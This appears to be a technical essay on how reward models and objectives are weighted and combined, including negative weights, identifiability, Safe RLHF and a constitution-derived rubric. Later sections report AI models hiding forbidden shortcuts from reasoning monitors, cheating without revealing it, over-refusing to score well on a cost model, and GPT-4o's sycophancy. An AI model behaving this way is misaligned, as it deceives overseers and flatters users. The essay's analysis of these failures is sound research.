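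Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, argued that restricting the weights can improve predictions even if the restrictions exclude the ideal weights, and found small gains in forecasts of gross national product. A restricted fit has fewer parameters to estimate, so chance patterns in the data affect it less.

Negative weights are an especially clear case of this problem. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that they emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights then vary a lot from sample to sample. An invented example shows why. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, and a forecaster wants the weights that sum to one and minimize the variance of the combined error. The best weight on the less accurate forecast depends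 on the correlation between the errors:

| Correlation | Best weight on the less accurate forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | −0.38 |
| 0.98 | −1.44 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the negative weight reduces the error variance by less than 2% compared with using the better forecast alone. But if the forecaster estimates a correlation of 0.98 when it is 0.90, the resulting weights raise the error variance by about 51%. According to Clemen and Winkler (1986), such estimates can be quite unstable without large data sets, particularly when the forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often seem to be.

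Most researchers therefore consider only convex combinations or set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues conclude that this has its merits but isn't optimal. Zou and colleagues explain one of the merits. With unbiased forecasts, requiring simplex weights has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances and then fitting with negative weights allowed. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the simplex constraint puts all the weight on the better forecast. The forecaster would get the same result from an ordinary fit after lowering the covariance from 1.045 to 1 and the variance of the worse forecast from 1.21 to 1.12. Lowering these estimates corrects them if they were too high by chance.

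Even when estimated weights aren't extreme, they often perform worse than a simple average. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) offers a theoretical explanation. An earlier literature review, *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), concluded that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

Stacking is machine learning's version of the problem. A developer collects the predictions of several models on data the models weren't trained on, then fits a regression that combines them. Leo Breiman's version, published in 1996, required every coefficient to be zero or positive. Ting and Witten (1999) report that this requirement was crucial for guaranteeing better predictions than the single best model.

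These results are a good reason for caution with reward models, which are often highly correlated too, but they probably understate how much negative weights could help. In the example with two unbiased forecasts, a negative weight can only reduce noise, and only slightly. With reward models, it can also remove a shared bias, which may be far larger than the noise. Estimating the weights is the harder part, because a developer has to pay for human judgements or construct tests with known answers, whereas forecasters eventually learn what hogs cost.

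### Remixing the objectives

Learning the objectives and the weights together, as personalized reward models do, creates another difficulty. Many combinations of the two make identical predictions, so the data can't determine which is right. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability.

In the running example without noise, any weights on $r_1$ and $r_2$ give

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,q + (2w_1 + w_2)\,\ell.$$

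A system could therefore use quality and length as its two objectives instead. A user with weights (−1, 2) on the old pair would have weights (1, 0) on the new one, and a user with (0.5, 0.5) would have (1, 1.5). Every user's reward for every response stays the same, but the first user no longer has a negative weight. We can therefore infer little about a user from a negative weight on a learned objective unless we know what that objective rewards.

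Eldagla and colleagues give the general argument. Put the $K$ objectives into the columns of a matrix $V$ and a user's weights into a vector $w$, so that the user's reward depends only on the product $Vw$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw,$$

so replacing $V$ by $VR$ and $w$ by $R^{-1}w$ changes no prediction. They consequently report only products such as $Vw$ and don't interpret individual columns. A column's similarity to a concept such as helpfulness could take any value, depending on the choice of $R$.

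They describe this as a cost of removing the simplex constraint. The constraint rules out many remixings, because the new weights must also be non-negative and sum to one, but it doesn't rule out all of them. If we replace $r_1$ and $r_2$ with $b_1 = q + 3\ell$ and $b_2 = q$, then $r_1 = \tfrac23 b_1 + \tfrac13 b_2$ and $r_2 = \tfrac13 b_1 + \tfrac23 b_2$, so every user with simplex weights on the old pair also has simplex weights on the new one. Both old objectives have a length bias, but $b_2$ has none. Without further assumptions, simplex weights don't identify the "true" objectives either.

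The problem disappears when a developer fixes the objectives in advance. If they are helpfulness, accuracy and verbosity, for example, and none is a combination of the others, each reward has only one set of weights. Those weights can still be hard to estimate if the objectives are highly correlated, for the same reason as in forecasting.

### Fits to ratings and survey answers

Collina and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the film-rating fits in the previous section, using 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. The target was GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge by common sense and intuition on a scale from 0 to 100. The 100 raters were rewritten versions of this prompt.

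In both experiments, Collina and colleagues chose the weights that minimized squared error on four fifths of the items, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. They varied the number of raters from 1 to 100 and averaged the results over 100 random orders of adding them.

| Weights on 100 raters | ETHICS: error compared with best single rater | Films: error compared with best single rater |
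|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, any sum | about 52% lower | about 75% lower |
| Simplex | about 52% lower | about 71% lower |

As with films, the plain average did poorly on ETHICS. The error of the fitted combinations fell by less and less as more raters joined. The non-negative fits put weight on only about 18 of the 100 raters for ETHICS and 26 for films.

Rewriting a single prompt may produce raters that are too similar, so Collina and colleagues repeated both experiments with six distinct starting prompts for each. The moral raters now included a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and the film raters included fans of action, comedy and romance. The fitted weights again clearly beat both the best single rater and the plain average.

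They also used OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research survey questions on topics such as gender, race and climate. It contains individual people's answers and the answer probabilities of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people per survey, they fitted weights on the models to match each person's answers. Non-negative weights consistently beat the best single model and usually matched or beat both simplex weights and the plain average. This test is more realistic than ETHICS because the targets come from real people and the models weren't variations on one prompt.

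None of these experiments included negative weights. They compare weights with a free sum to weights that sum to one, so they test only the effect of the sum. The sum can matter because the combination has to match the ratings themselves, not just their order. If the AI raters gave most films higher ratings than people did, weights summing to less than one would lower all the combined ratings. The fits had no constant term that could do this instead, so adding one might remove part of the advantage on films.

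Fits with signed weights would probably have given some of the unused raters negative weights, which could only have reduced the error on the fitting data. The effect on new data is hard to predict because the raters came from variations on the same prompts and were probably highly correlated. Radchenko and colleagues found that estimated weights are unreliable when correlations are high.

### A direct comparison on invented and real users

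Eldagla and colleagues come closest to directly testing the effect of allowing negative weights. They compare *LoRe*, which requires simplex weights, with their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), which allows signed weights. Both methods use the same existing reward model's internal representation of each response, a list of 4,096 numbers. Each method learns $K$ objectives as weighted sums of these numbers and gives each user one weight per objective.

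RBD splits each user's weights into a part $\bar w$ that all users share and a personal part $\delta_u$:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u.$$

The fit minimizes the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus separate penalties on the size of the shared reward and the size of the personal deviations $\delta_u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same reward, and comparing the full model with this version shows how much the deviations contribute.

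Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users to check that the method can find personal preferences at all. Each user liked some traits and disliked others, and all judged responses from the same pool. The existing reward model predicted 48% of their choices, and the best single reward for all users predicted 52%.

| Method | Objectives | Accuracy on artificial users |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* (simplex) | 1 | 50.9% |
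| RBD (signed) | 1 | 89.0% |
| *LoRe* (simplex) | 2 | 88.8% |

With a second objective, *LoRe* can learn the opposite of the first, and the difference from RBD disappears. This is expected because signed weights are equivalent to negated objectives.

With one objective, RBD can only give a user the shared ranking or its reverse. Since this predicts 89% of choices correctly, most of the artificial users must belong to one of two opposing camps. This is close to the best case for signed weights, which Eldagla and colleagues had also used to generate the preferences.

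The experiment on real users used Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. It included 200 people who had judged English responses, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and repeated the fits with five random seeds. The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. With five or more objectives, RBD was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than that model, and *LoRe* was 3.2 points less accurate.

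Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap of more than six points to regularization, the penalties that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, rather than to signed weights. *LoRe* predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorized the training data. RBD predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the new ones.

Their results with a single objective support this explanation. *LoRe* then has much less room to memorize because all users share one reward, and its accuracy was only 0.4 points below that of the existing reward model. RBD was still about 3 points above. RBD's weights could have reversed the ranking for some users, but did so in only 13 of 1,000 cases (200 users in each of five runs). Removing the personal weights changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy therefore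 came from the shared rewards rather than the signs of the weights.

The comparison could also be more even. *LoRe*'s code includes an optional penalty that pulls the learned objectives towards the existing reward model, and Eldagla and colleagues switched it off. They reasoned that this matched the published method and was the most favourable setting. But *LoRe* performed worse than the existing reward model, so the penalty might well have helped. RBD's penalties, by contrast, were tuned on a separate part of the data. A cleaner test would use RBD's penalties with both kinds of weights.

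### Why the personal weights added nothing

The personal weights also didn't help when there were more objectives. Across all settings, removing these weights changed RBD's accuracy on Community Alignment by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the penalty on personal deviations was too strong, but found no benefit at any value they tried from 0 to 16. They also tested whether users had provided too little data, but found no gain for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

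Personal weights did not improve predictions for new users either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the objectives and the shared weights on 140 people, then estimated personal weights for 60 others. The shared reward alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Personal weights learned from 5 comparisons mostly fit noise and lowered accuracy to 65.4%. With 50 comparisons, accuracy was still only 66.1%.

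They also found no reliable benefit on PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries, although the median user had only 15 held-out comparisons. To see whether so little data could reveal personal preferences, they altered PRISM's response representations so that two groups of users had exactly opposite preferences on one trait. RBD's accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so they would have detected strong, opposed preferences in the original data.

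Signed weights were very useful when users wanted opposite things, but made no measurable difference on two datasets of real preferences. People in these datasets may mostly agree on what makes a response better, or their differences may be too weak or too complicated for this method to detect. These comparisons also cover only disagreements between users, so they don't test whether negative weights could remove a bias that several reward models share, which is their purpose in the running example.

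### The fault in *LoRe*'s earlier results

In *LoRe*, Bose and colleagues originally reported much better results, with 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for both familiar and new users, compared with 62.5% overall for a single reward fitted to everyone. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce such figures and found a fault in the published data-preparation code.

The code stored each chosen response as text but each rejected response as a list, so converting them into input for the reward model left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses. A model could then identify the chosen response just by its lack of brackets. The test data had the same fault, so this worked there too.

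With the faulty data, accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, it dropped to about 59%, roughly equal to the existing reward model. The fault had also made all of *LoRe*'s objectives converge on the same thing, namely detecting the brackets. The *LoRe* authors confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published accuracies. (The code also used the wrong part of the existing reward model as its reference, which Eldagla and colleagues corrected as well.)

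Bose and colleagues also tested *LoRe* on PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, and reported 93.8% accuracy in the most diverse setting, compared with 86.4% for a single shared reward. These users suit the simplex particularly well, because their preferences were simplex-weighted averages of ten reward models. Eldagla and colleagues' artificial users suited signed weights in the same way. Tests on simulated users can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not which assumptions fit real people.

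### Signed weights in PReF

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, PReF, which leaves the user weights unconstrained. The paper's simulated users show why this can be convenient. Each user has two traits, drawn from seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as a preference for long or for short answers. Seven objectives could cover all 14 traits with signed weights, but non-negative weights would need at least eight objectives.

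PReF has the same identifiability problem as RBD. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that either the weights or the objectives tended to become very large during training, and concluded that this happens because remixing them doesn't change the predictions. They added a penalty on the squared size of the user weights and chose the starting values with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. Removing either measure made the results vary more between training runs. The penalty limits the scale of the weights but can't determine which objectives are right, because rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length.

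For a new user, PReF keeps the objectives fixed and estimates only the weights, again with a penalty on their size. It chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This reduces one of the main drawbacks of free weights, the amount of data needed to estimate them.

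Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses so that the system could learn their weights, then judged 15 personalized responses against GPT-4o's standard ones. The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This shows that a system with free weights can learn useful preferences from a few answers, but the test included no version with non-negative weights, so we can't tell whether the negative weights were responsible.

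Lee and colleagues later ran both methods on PersonalLLM, using a smaller language model than Bose and colleagues had. In the most diverse setting, they got these accuracies:

| Method | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Single shared reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |

PReF leads on familiar users but drops sharply on new ones, as one would expect if free weights overfitted a few comparisons. However, Lee and colleagues describe both methods as using simplex weights, while PReF's own paper leaves its weights free, so it's unclear whether the version they tested allowed negative weights. The methods also differ in how they train and regularize the objectives, which could produce the same pattern. *LoRe* did slightly worse than the single shared reward in this test, even though the simulated users had simplex weights.

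## Penalties in trained reward systems

Developers often use a negative weight to make a model less likely to write too much, flatter its users or help with harmful requests. The minus sign can come from a user's request, from a developer who builds it into each objective or puts it in front of a separately learned cost, or from a procedure that fits the weights to data.

### A user's weight on verbosity

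Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), a method from Wang and colleagues, lets users ask for weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. The user sets the negative weight, and the model learns during training to follow such requests.

A reward model was first trained to predict ratings of helpfulness and verbosity on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a long answer gets 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one gets 65 and 45. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, the totals are 20 and 25, so the shorter answer wins. With weights of 1 and 0, the longer one wins by 70 to 65.

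For each training prompt, they then drew five pairs of weights at random. A language model wrote 16 responses for each pair, and they kept only the response with the highest total. They then fine-tuned a model on these responses, with the weights written into the system prompt. They did this four times, each time using the latest model to write the responses.

The weights on helpfulness and verbosity ranged from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), so verbosity never had a positive weight. Wang and colleagues saw no need for one, because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together. Training for helpfulness alone makes answers longer, so a user who wants the length to stay the same needs a negative weight on verbosity.

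On 2,000 held-out prompts, the DPA model offered a better trade-off between the two scores than three comparison models, and each round of training improved it further. One of the three, Zephyr, was trained on the same prompts by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. However, the scores came from the same reward model that had selected DPA's training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges the answers, DPA was competitive with Zephyr but not clearly ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo and their reward model have different preferences.

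### Requests outside the trained range

A user might want a stronger verbosity penalty than any the model saw in training, such as (0.5, −0.87), or might want longer answers. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested requests for longer answers by giving the DPA model eight pairs of weights that reward verbosity, from (0.98, 0.17) to (0.71, 0.71).

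For each pair, the experiment compared two ways of getting five candidate responses. In the baseline, all five requests specified the target weights. In the alternative, each request specified a different pair of weights within 30 degrees of the target when drawn as arrows. In both cases, the final answer was the response with the highest total score under the target weights. The table shows how often judges preferred the alternative's answer on prompts from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset.

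| Model | Target weights | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | (0.94, 0.34) | 58% | 53% | 51% |
| DPA | (0.71, 0.71) | 69% | 61% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | (0.94, 0.34) | 59% | 53% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | (0.71, 0.71) | 94% | 84% | 86% |

Mao and colleagues take the growing advantage as a sign that the DPA model gets worse as requests move away from its training range. That may be part of the explanation, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's advantage grew even more, and it has no such range because it wasn't trained on weights. Five different requests may just produce a more varied set of responses to choose from. On another dataset, HelpSteer, Claude's preference for the alternative with the DPA model didn't grow with distance. It was 55% at the nearest target and 52% at the farthest. The study also provides no direct evidence about penalties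 stronger than (0.71, −0.71), since all its verbosity weights were positive.

### Subtracting verbosity before averaging

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024), which shares four authors with DPA, moves the penalty into the reward model itself. Its model, ArmoRM, scores each response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A softmax gate of the kind described earlier then sets the weights for each prompt.

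Most of the objectives turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. The paper notes that non-negative gate weights would pass this bias on to the total, so ArmoRM corrects each objective first:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is chosen to make the correlation between $r_i'$ and the verbosity score zero on a reference dataset. The gate weights $g_i(x)$ then multiply the corrected scores:

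$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i' = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

The right-hand side is a signed combination of the original scores, even though no gate weight is negative.

In the running example, suppose the verbosity score is the length $\ell$, and length is unrelated to quality in the reference data. Then $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, and both corrected objectives equal $q$, so every choice of gate weights gives true quality.

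Whether scores are corrected before or after averaging matters because the right penalty depends on the gate's weights. Subtracting a fixed $1.5\ell$ after averaging would give $q + 0.5\ell$ on prompts where the gate puts all the weight on $r_1$, which still rewards padding, and $q - 0.5\ell$ where it puts all the weight on $r_2$, which penalizes length. Correcting each score first adjusts the penalty to the weights automatically. It also affects the gate's training on human comparisons. If raters prefer long answers and the scores are uncorrected, the gate could learn to give more weight to the objectives with the largest length bias.

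A corrected objective can have zero correlation with length and still be biased. If longer answers in the reference data really are better by an average of half a point per hundred words, the multipliers become 2.5 and 1.5. Both corrected objectives are then $q - 0.5\ell$, so the correction also removes credit that the longer answers deserved. In addition, ArmoRM uses rank correlation, and a sum of scores that each have zero rank correlation with verbosity can still have a small rank correlation with it.

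ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model more than 40 times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3. The comparison with the Bradley-Terry model doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity correction, because ArmoRM also added the separate objectives and the gate.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, probed the released ArmoRM with pairs of responses that differed in a single feature. Length made almost no difference, but ArmoRM rewarded confident wording and formatting. This evidence is weak because there were only two or three pairs per feature. The result fits ArmoRM's design, though, since subtracting verbosity corrects other shared biases only to the extent that they correlate with verbosity.

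### A penalty that sets its own size

A developer may know how much harm is acceptable without knowing what weight would achieve it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lets training find the weight. Annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harm. For example, a model asked how to become a serial killer might give a detailed answer, which is more helpful in the narrow sense, or refuse, which is less harmful.

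The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harm comparisons train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. This gives the scores a meaningful zero, which a limit on cost requires and ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack.

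The aim is to maximize average helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting score for a response as

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harm. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and when it is below, $\lambda$ falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

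$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is a running estimate of how far the average cost is above the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. If the cost is 2 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.82. Because each step multiplies $\lambda$ by a positive number, it can come close to zero but never become negative.

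The multiplier $\lambda$ cannot be negative because $d$ is only an upper limit on cost. Suppose $d = 0$ and the model's average cost is −1, so it is safer than required. With $\lambda = -1$, the score would be $r + c$, and training would reward the model for becoming more harmful. A multiplier that could take either sign would enforce a cost of exactly $d$ instead of at most $d$.

*Safe RLHF-V* also divides the two terms by $1 + \lambda$, which gives helpfulness a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the negated cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 3$, for example, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The weights sum to one, so the method stays on the simplex when the objectives are listed as helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer chooses in advance to count harm against a response, and the size of the penalty is set during training.

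Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds, and human evaluators found it both more helpful and less harmful. They also report that the adjustable multiplier balanced the two goals better than fixed weights.

A set of responses can satisfy a limit on average cost even if some individual responses exceed it. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every response, then relaxed it to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes stricter successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

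### A rubric drawn from a constitution

Safe RLHF puts all harm into one number. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead split a reward into many narrow items whose weights a developer can read and change. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and a supporting quotation. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful, and the rest cover matters such as honesty and human oversight.

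When a behaviour can go wrong in two directions, the rubric has an item for each, such as one for excessively harsh feedback and one for excessively soft feedback. On a single scale from harsh to soft, any weight other than zero would favour one of the extremes. With two items, a developer can penalize both.

Many of the items rarely came up in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of them. These were the items whose scores varied enough to be informative, plus any that they planned to adjust. They worked with three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate responses on the 89 items, then separately ranked the responses by how well they followed the full constitution. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores $\phi_i$,

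$$r_\beta(x,y) = \sum_i \beta_i\, \phi_i(x,y),$$

with the weights $\beta_i$ chosen to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. The fit extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, and it lets each weight take either sign.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's fitted weight on it was positive, while Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gemma's weight doesn't prove that its rankings favored sycophancy itself. The fit estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and if sycophancy often appears together with qualities that Gemma ranked highly, the sycophancy weight may partly reflect those qualities. Either way, the fitted reward raised the scores of sycophantic responses, and this was visible in the weights.

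### Penalizing sycophancy

Praise isn't always sycophantic, because the work may deserve it. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the grader compare each response with a fresh reply to the same request, minus the user's opinion. One item measures how far the response moved towards what the user wanted to hear. A second, called performative independence, measures how far it moved away. They subtracted both from the fitted reward $r_0$:

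$$r' = r_0 - b\,\sigma\,\big(g_{\text{sycophancy}} + g_{\text{independence}}\big).$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward across the candidate responses. Without the second item, a model could avoid the penalty by disagreeing with users for no reason. The strengths tested were 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and infinity. At infinity, the reward selects the candidates with the lowest combined score on the two items and uses everything else only to break ties.

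For each training prompt, the response with the highest adjusted reward was chosen from a prepared pool with one response for each rating from 1 to 5. The models were fine-tuned on these choices, then asked to rate new texts, once after the user said they liked the text and once after the user said they disliked it. The average difference between the two ratings measures how much the user's opinion sways the model.

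Stronger penalties substantially reduced this gap in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, although the training texts included only poems and mathematical solutions. At the higher penalty strengths, it was smaller than in the existing models that Gaebler and colleagues used for comparison. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following did not consistently decline as the penalty grew.

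The gap didn't disappear, partly because of grading errors. If the grader mistakenly gives a sycophantic response a low sycophancy score, even an infinite penalty won't prevent that response from being selected. A larger weight magnifies such errors along with the real differences, and signed weights have the same problem with noise.

Gaebler and colleagues changed other weights in the same way. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount made all three models more conservative, including on political topics outside the training data. Raising the weights on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the political weights had only a limited effect on helpfulness, and vice versa, though a strong weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal.

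### Fixing the signs in advance

A second version of the fit required weights to be non-negative for desirable behaviours and non-positive for undesirable ones, but left the two items for political arguments unconstrained. For all other items, the constitution therefore determined the sign of each weight, and the rankings determined only its size. This is equivalent to giving each undesirable behaviour a minus sign and then using non-negative weights. The results were similar to those of the unconstrained version.

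Fixing the sign of a weight prevents the fitted reward from favouring a bad behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty. If an unconstrained fit to the rankings would give sycophancy a positive weight, as it did with Gemma's, a constrained fit will typically set that weight to zero. To penalise sycophancy, a developer still has to choose a negative weight by hand.

### What the features leave out

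Signs made much less difference in a test of gender bias. The models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and the other in an occupation where at most 10% are. Only the person's name and pronouns varied. Gaebler and colleagues then corrupted the preference data by reversing preferences that went against the gender stereotype, raising the probability of reversal from 0 to 1 in steps. They trained both ordinary neural reward models and rubric-based ones on the corrupted data.

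When neural reward models selected the training responses, GPT-OSS made more stereotypical recommendations as the corruption increased, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. With rubric-based rewards, the share of stereotypical job recommendations changed little, whether or not the signs were fixed. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results.

The rubric can measure whether a model treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. Suppose a model recommends nursing when it doesn't know the person's gender. If it recommends nursing to a woman and engineering to a man, it departs from this neutral answer once, for the man. If the recommendations are swapped, it also departs once, for the woman. The rubric item gives both patterns the same total score, so no positive or negative weight on it can favour the stereotype over its reverse.

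If two responses get the same score on every feature, every weighted sum ranks them equally. The choice of features therefore determines which preferences a reward can express, and restricting the signs of the weights rules out some of those. The sign mattered for sycophancy because the rubric had an item that measured it, but no item measured the stereotype, so the signs of the weights could have little effect on it.

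The protection is imperfect because other items might correlate with stereotypical recommendations. The test also favoured the rubric somewhat. Its weights came from 200 corrupted job comparisons and about 600 untouched rankings from other tasks, while the neural models were fine-tuned on 400 corrupted job comparisons alone. Leaving out a feature also means that a developer can't directly penalize the behaviour it would have measured, and training may push the model towards that behaviour.

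### Hiding a behaviour instead of dropping it

The main objection to penalties is that they act on a measurement of a behaviour, so a model can lower its penalty either by dropping the behaviour or by making it harder to detect. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in a fraction $s$ of its tasks and mentions it in its written reasoning in a fraction $m$ of those cases. A penalty based on the reasoning then applies in a fraction $sm$ of tasks. Halving $m$ reduces the penalty as much as halving $s$ but leaves the number of shortcuts unchanged.

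*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google cites this to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had seen the same effect when they deliberately penalized a model for reasoning about cheating. The model often kept cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

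Avoiding negative weights would not have prevented this, because a reward for reasoning that mentions no shortcuts gives a model the same incentive as a penalty for reasoning that mentions them. The risk depends on how easily the model can change the score without changing the behaviour. A word count is hard to fake, although a model can shorten an answer by cutting useful material instead of padding. Refusals can score well under a cost model, so a model may start refusing harmless requests. The sycophancy grader does not score tone or warmth, so a model can't do well on it just by sounding less flattering.

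Gaebler and colleagues have some evidence that the penalty changed the behaviour itself. They measured the trained models' gap in ratings, which is separate from the rubric scores used in training, and the gap also shrank on a new type of text. But the models learned from fixed pools of prepared responses, so they had little chance to find ways to fool the grader. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and training reinforces whatever scores well. The paper leaves open how the rubric would hold up in that setting.

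### When other rewards outweigh a restraint

A restraint can also fail because a developer adds another signal to the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

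OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and user feedback scores it two points above. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer's total lead is

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

The candid answer scores higher when $w$ is below one third. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, although neither signal has changed and both weights are still positive. Other terms can outweigh an explicit penalty in the same way.

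OpenAI's other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release tested specifically for sycophancy. Giving sycophancy its own weight, as Gaebler and colleagues did, would make such a restraint easier to see. The restraint's effect would still depend on the rest of the reward, so a developer would need to test for sycophancy again after adding a new signal.

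## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A developer can offer a range of trade-offs, for example between helpfulness and caution, by training several models with different weights. Some trade-offs may be missing however finely the developer varies the weights. The table illustrates why, using the average scores of four invented policies on two objectives. A policy is a model's way of responding, described by the probabilities of its responses.

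| Policy | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front contains the outcomes that no available policy dominates. Here C dominates D, but nothing dominates A, B or C, so these three form the front.

### A compromise that no weights select

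With weights $w$ and $1-w$, A's total is $w$, B's is $1-w$ and C's is 0.4. At least one of A and B always scores 0.5 or more, so C never has the highest total.

Allowing negative weights doesn't make C optimal. For any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, C's total is $0.4(w_1 + w_2)$. If the weights have a positive sum, the larger one is at least half of that sum, so A or B beats C. If the sum is negative, C's total is negative, and D beats it because D's total is zero. If the sum is zero and the weights aren't both zero, one weight is positive, and the policy that scores 1 on that objective beats C.

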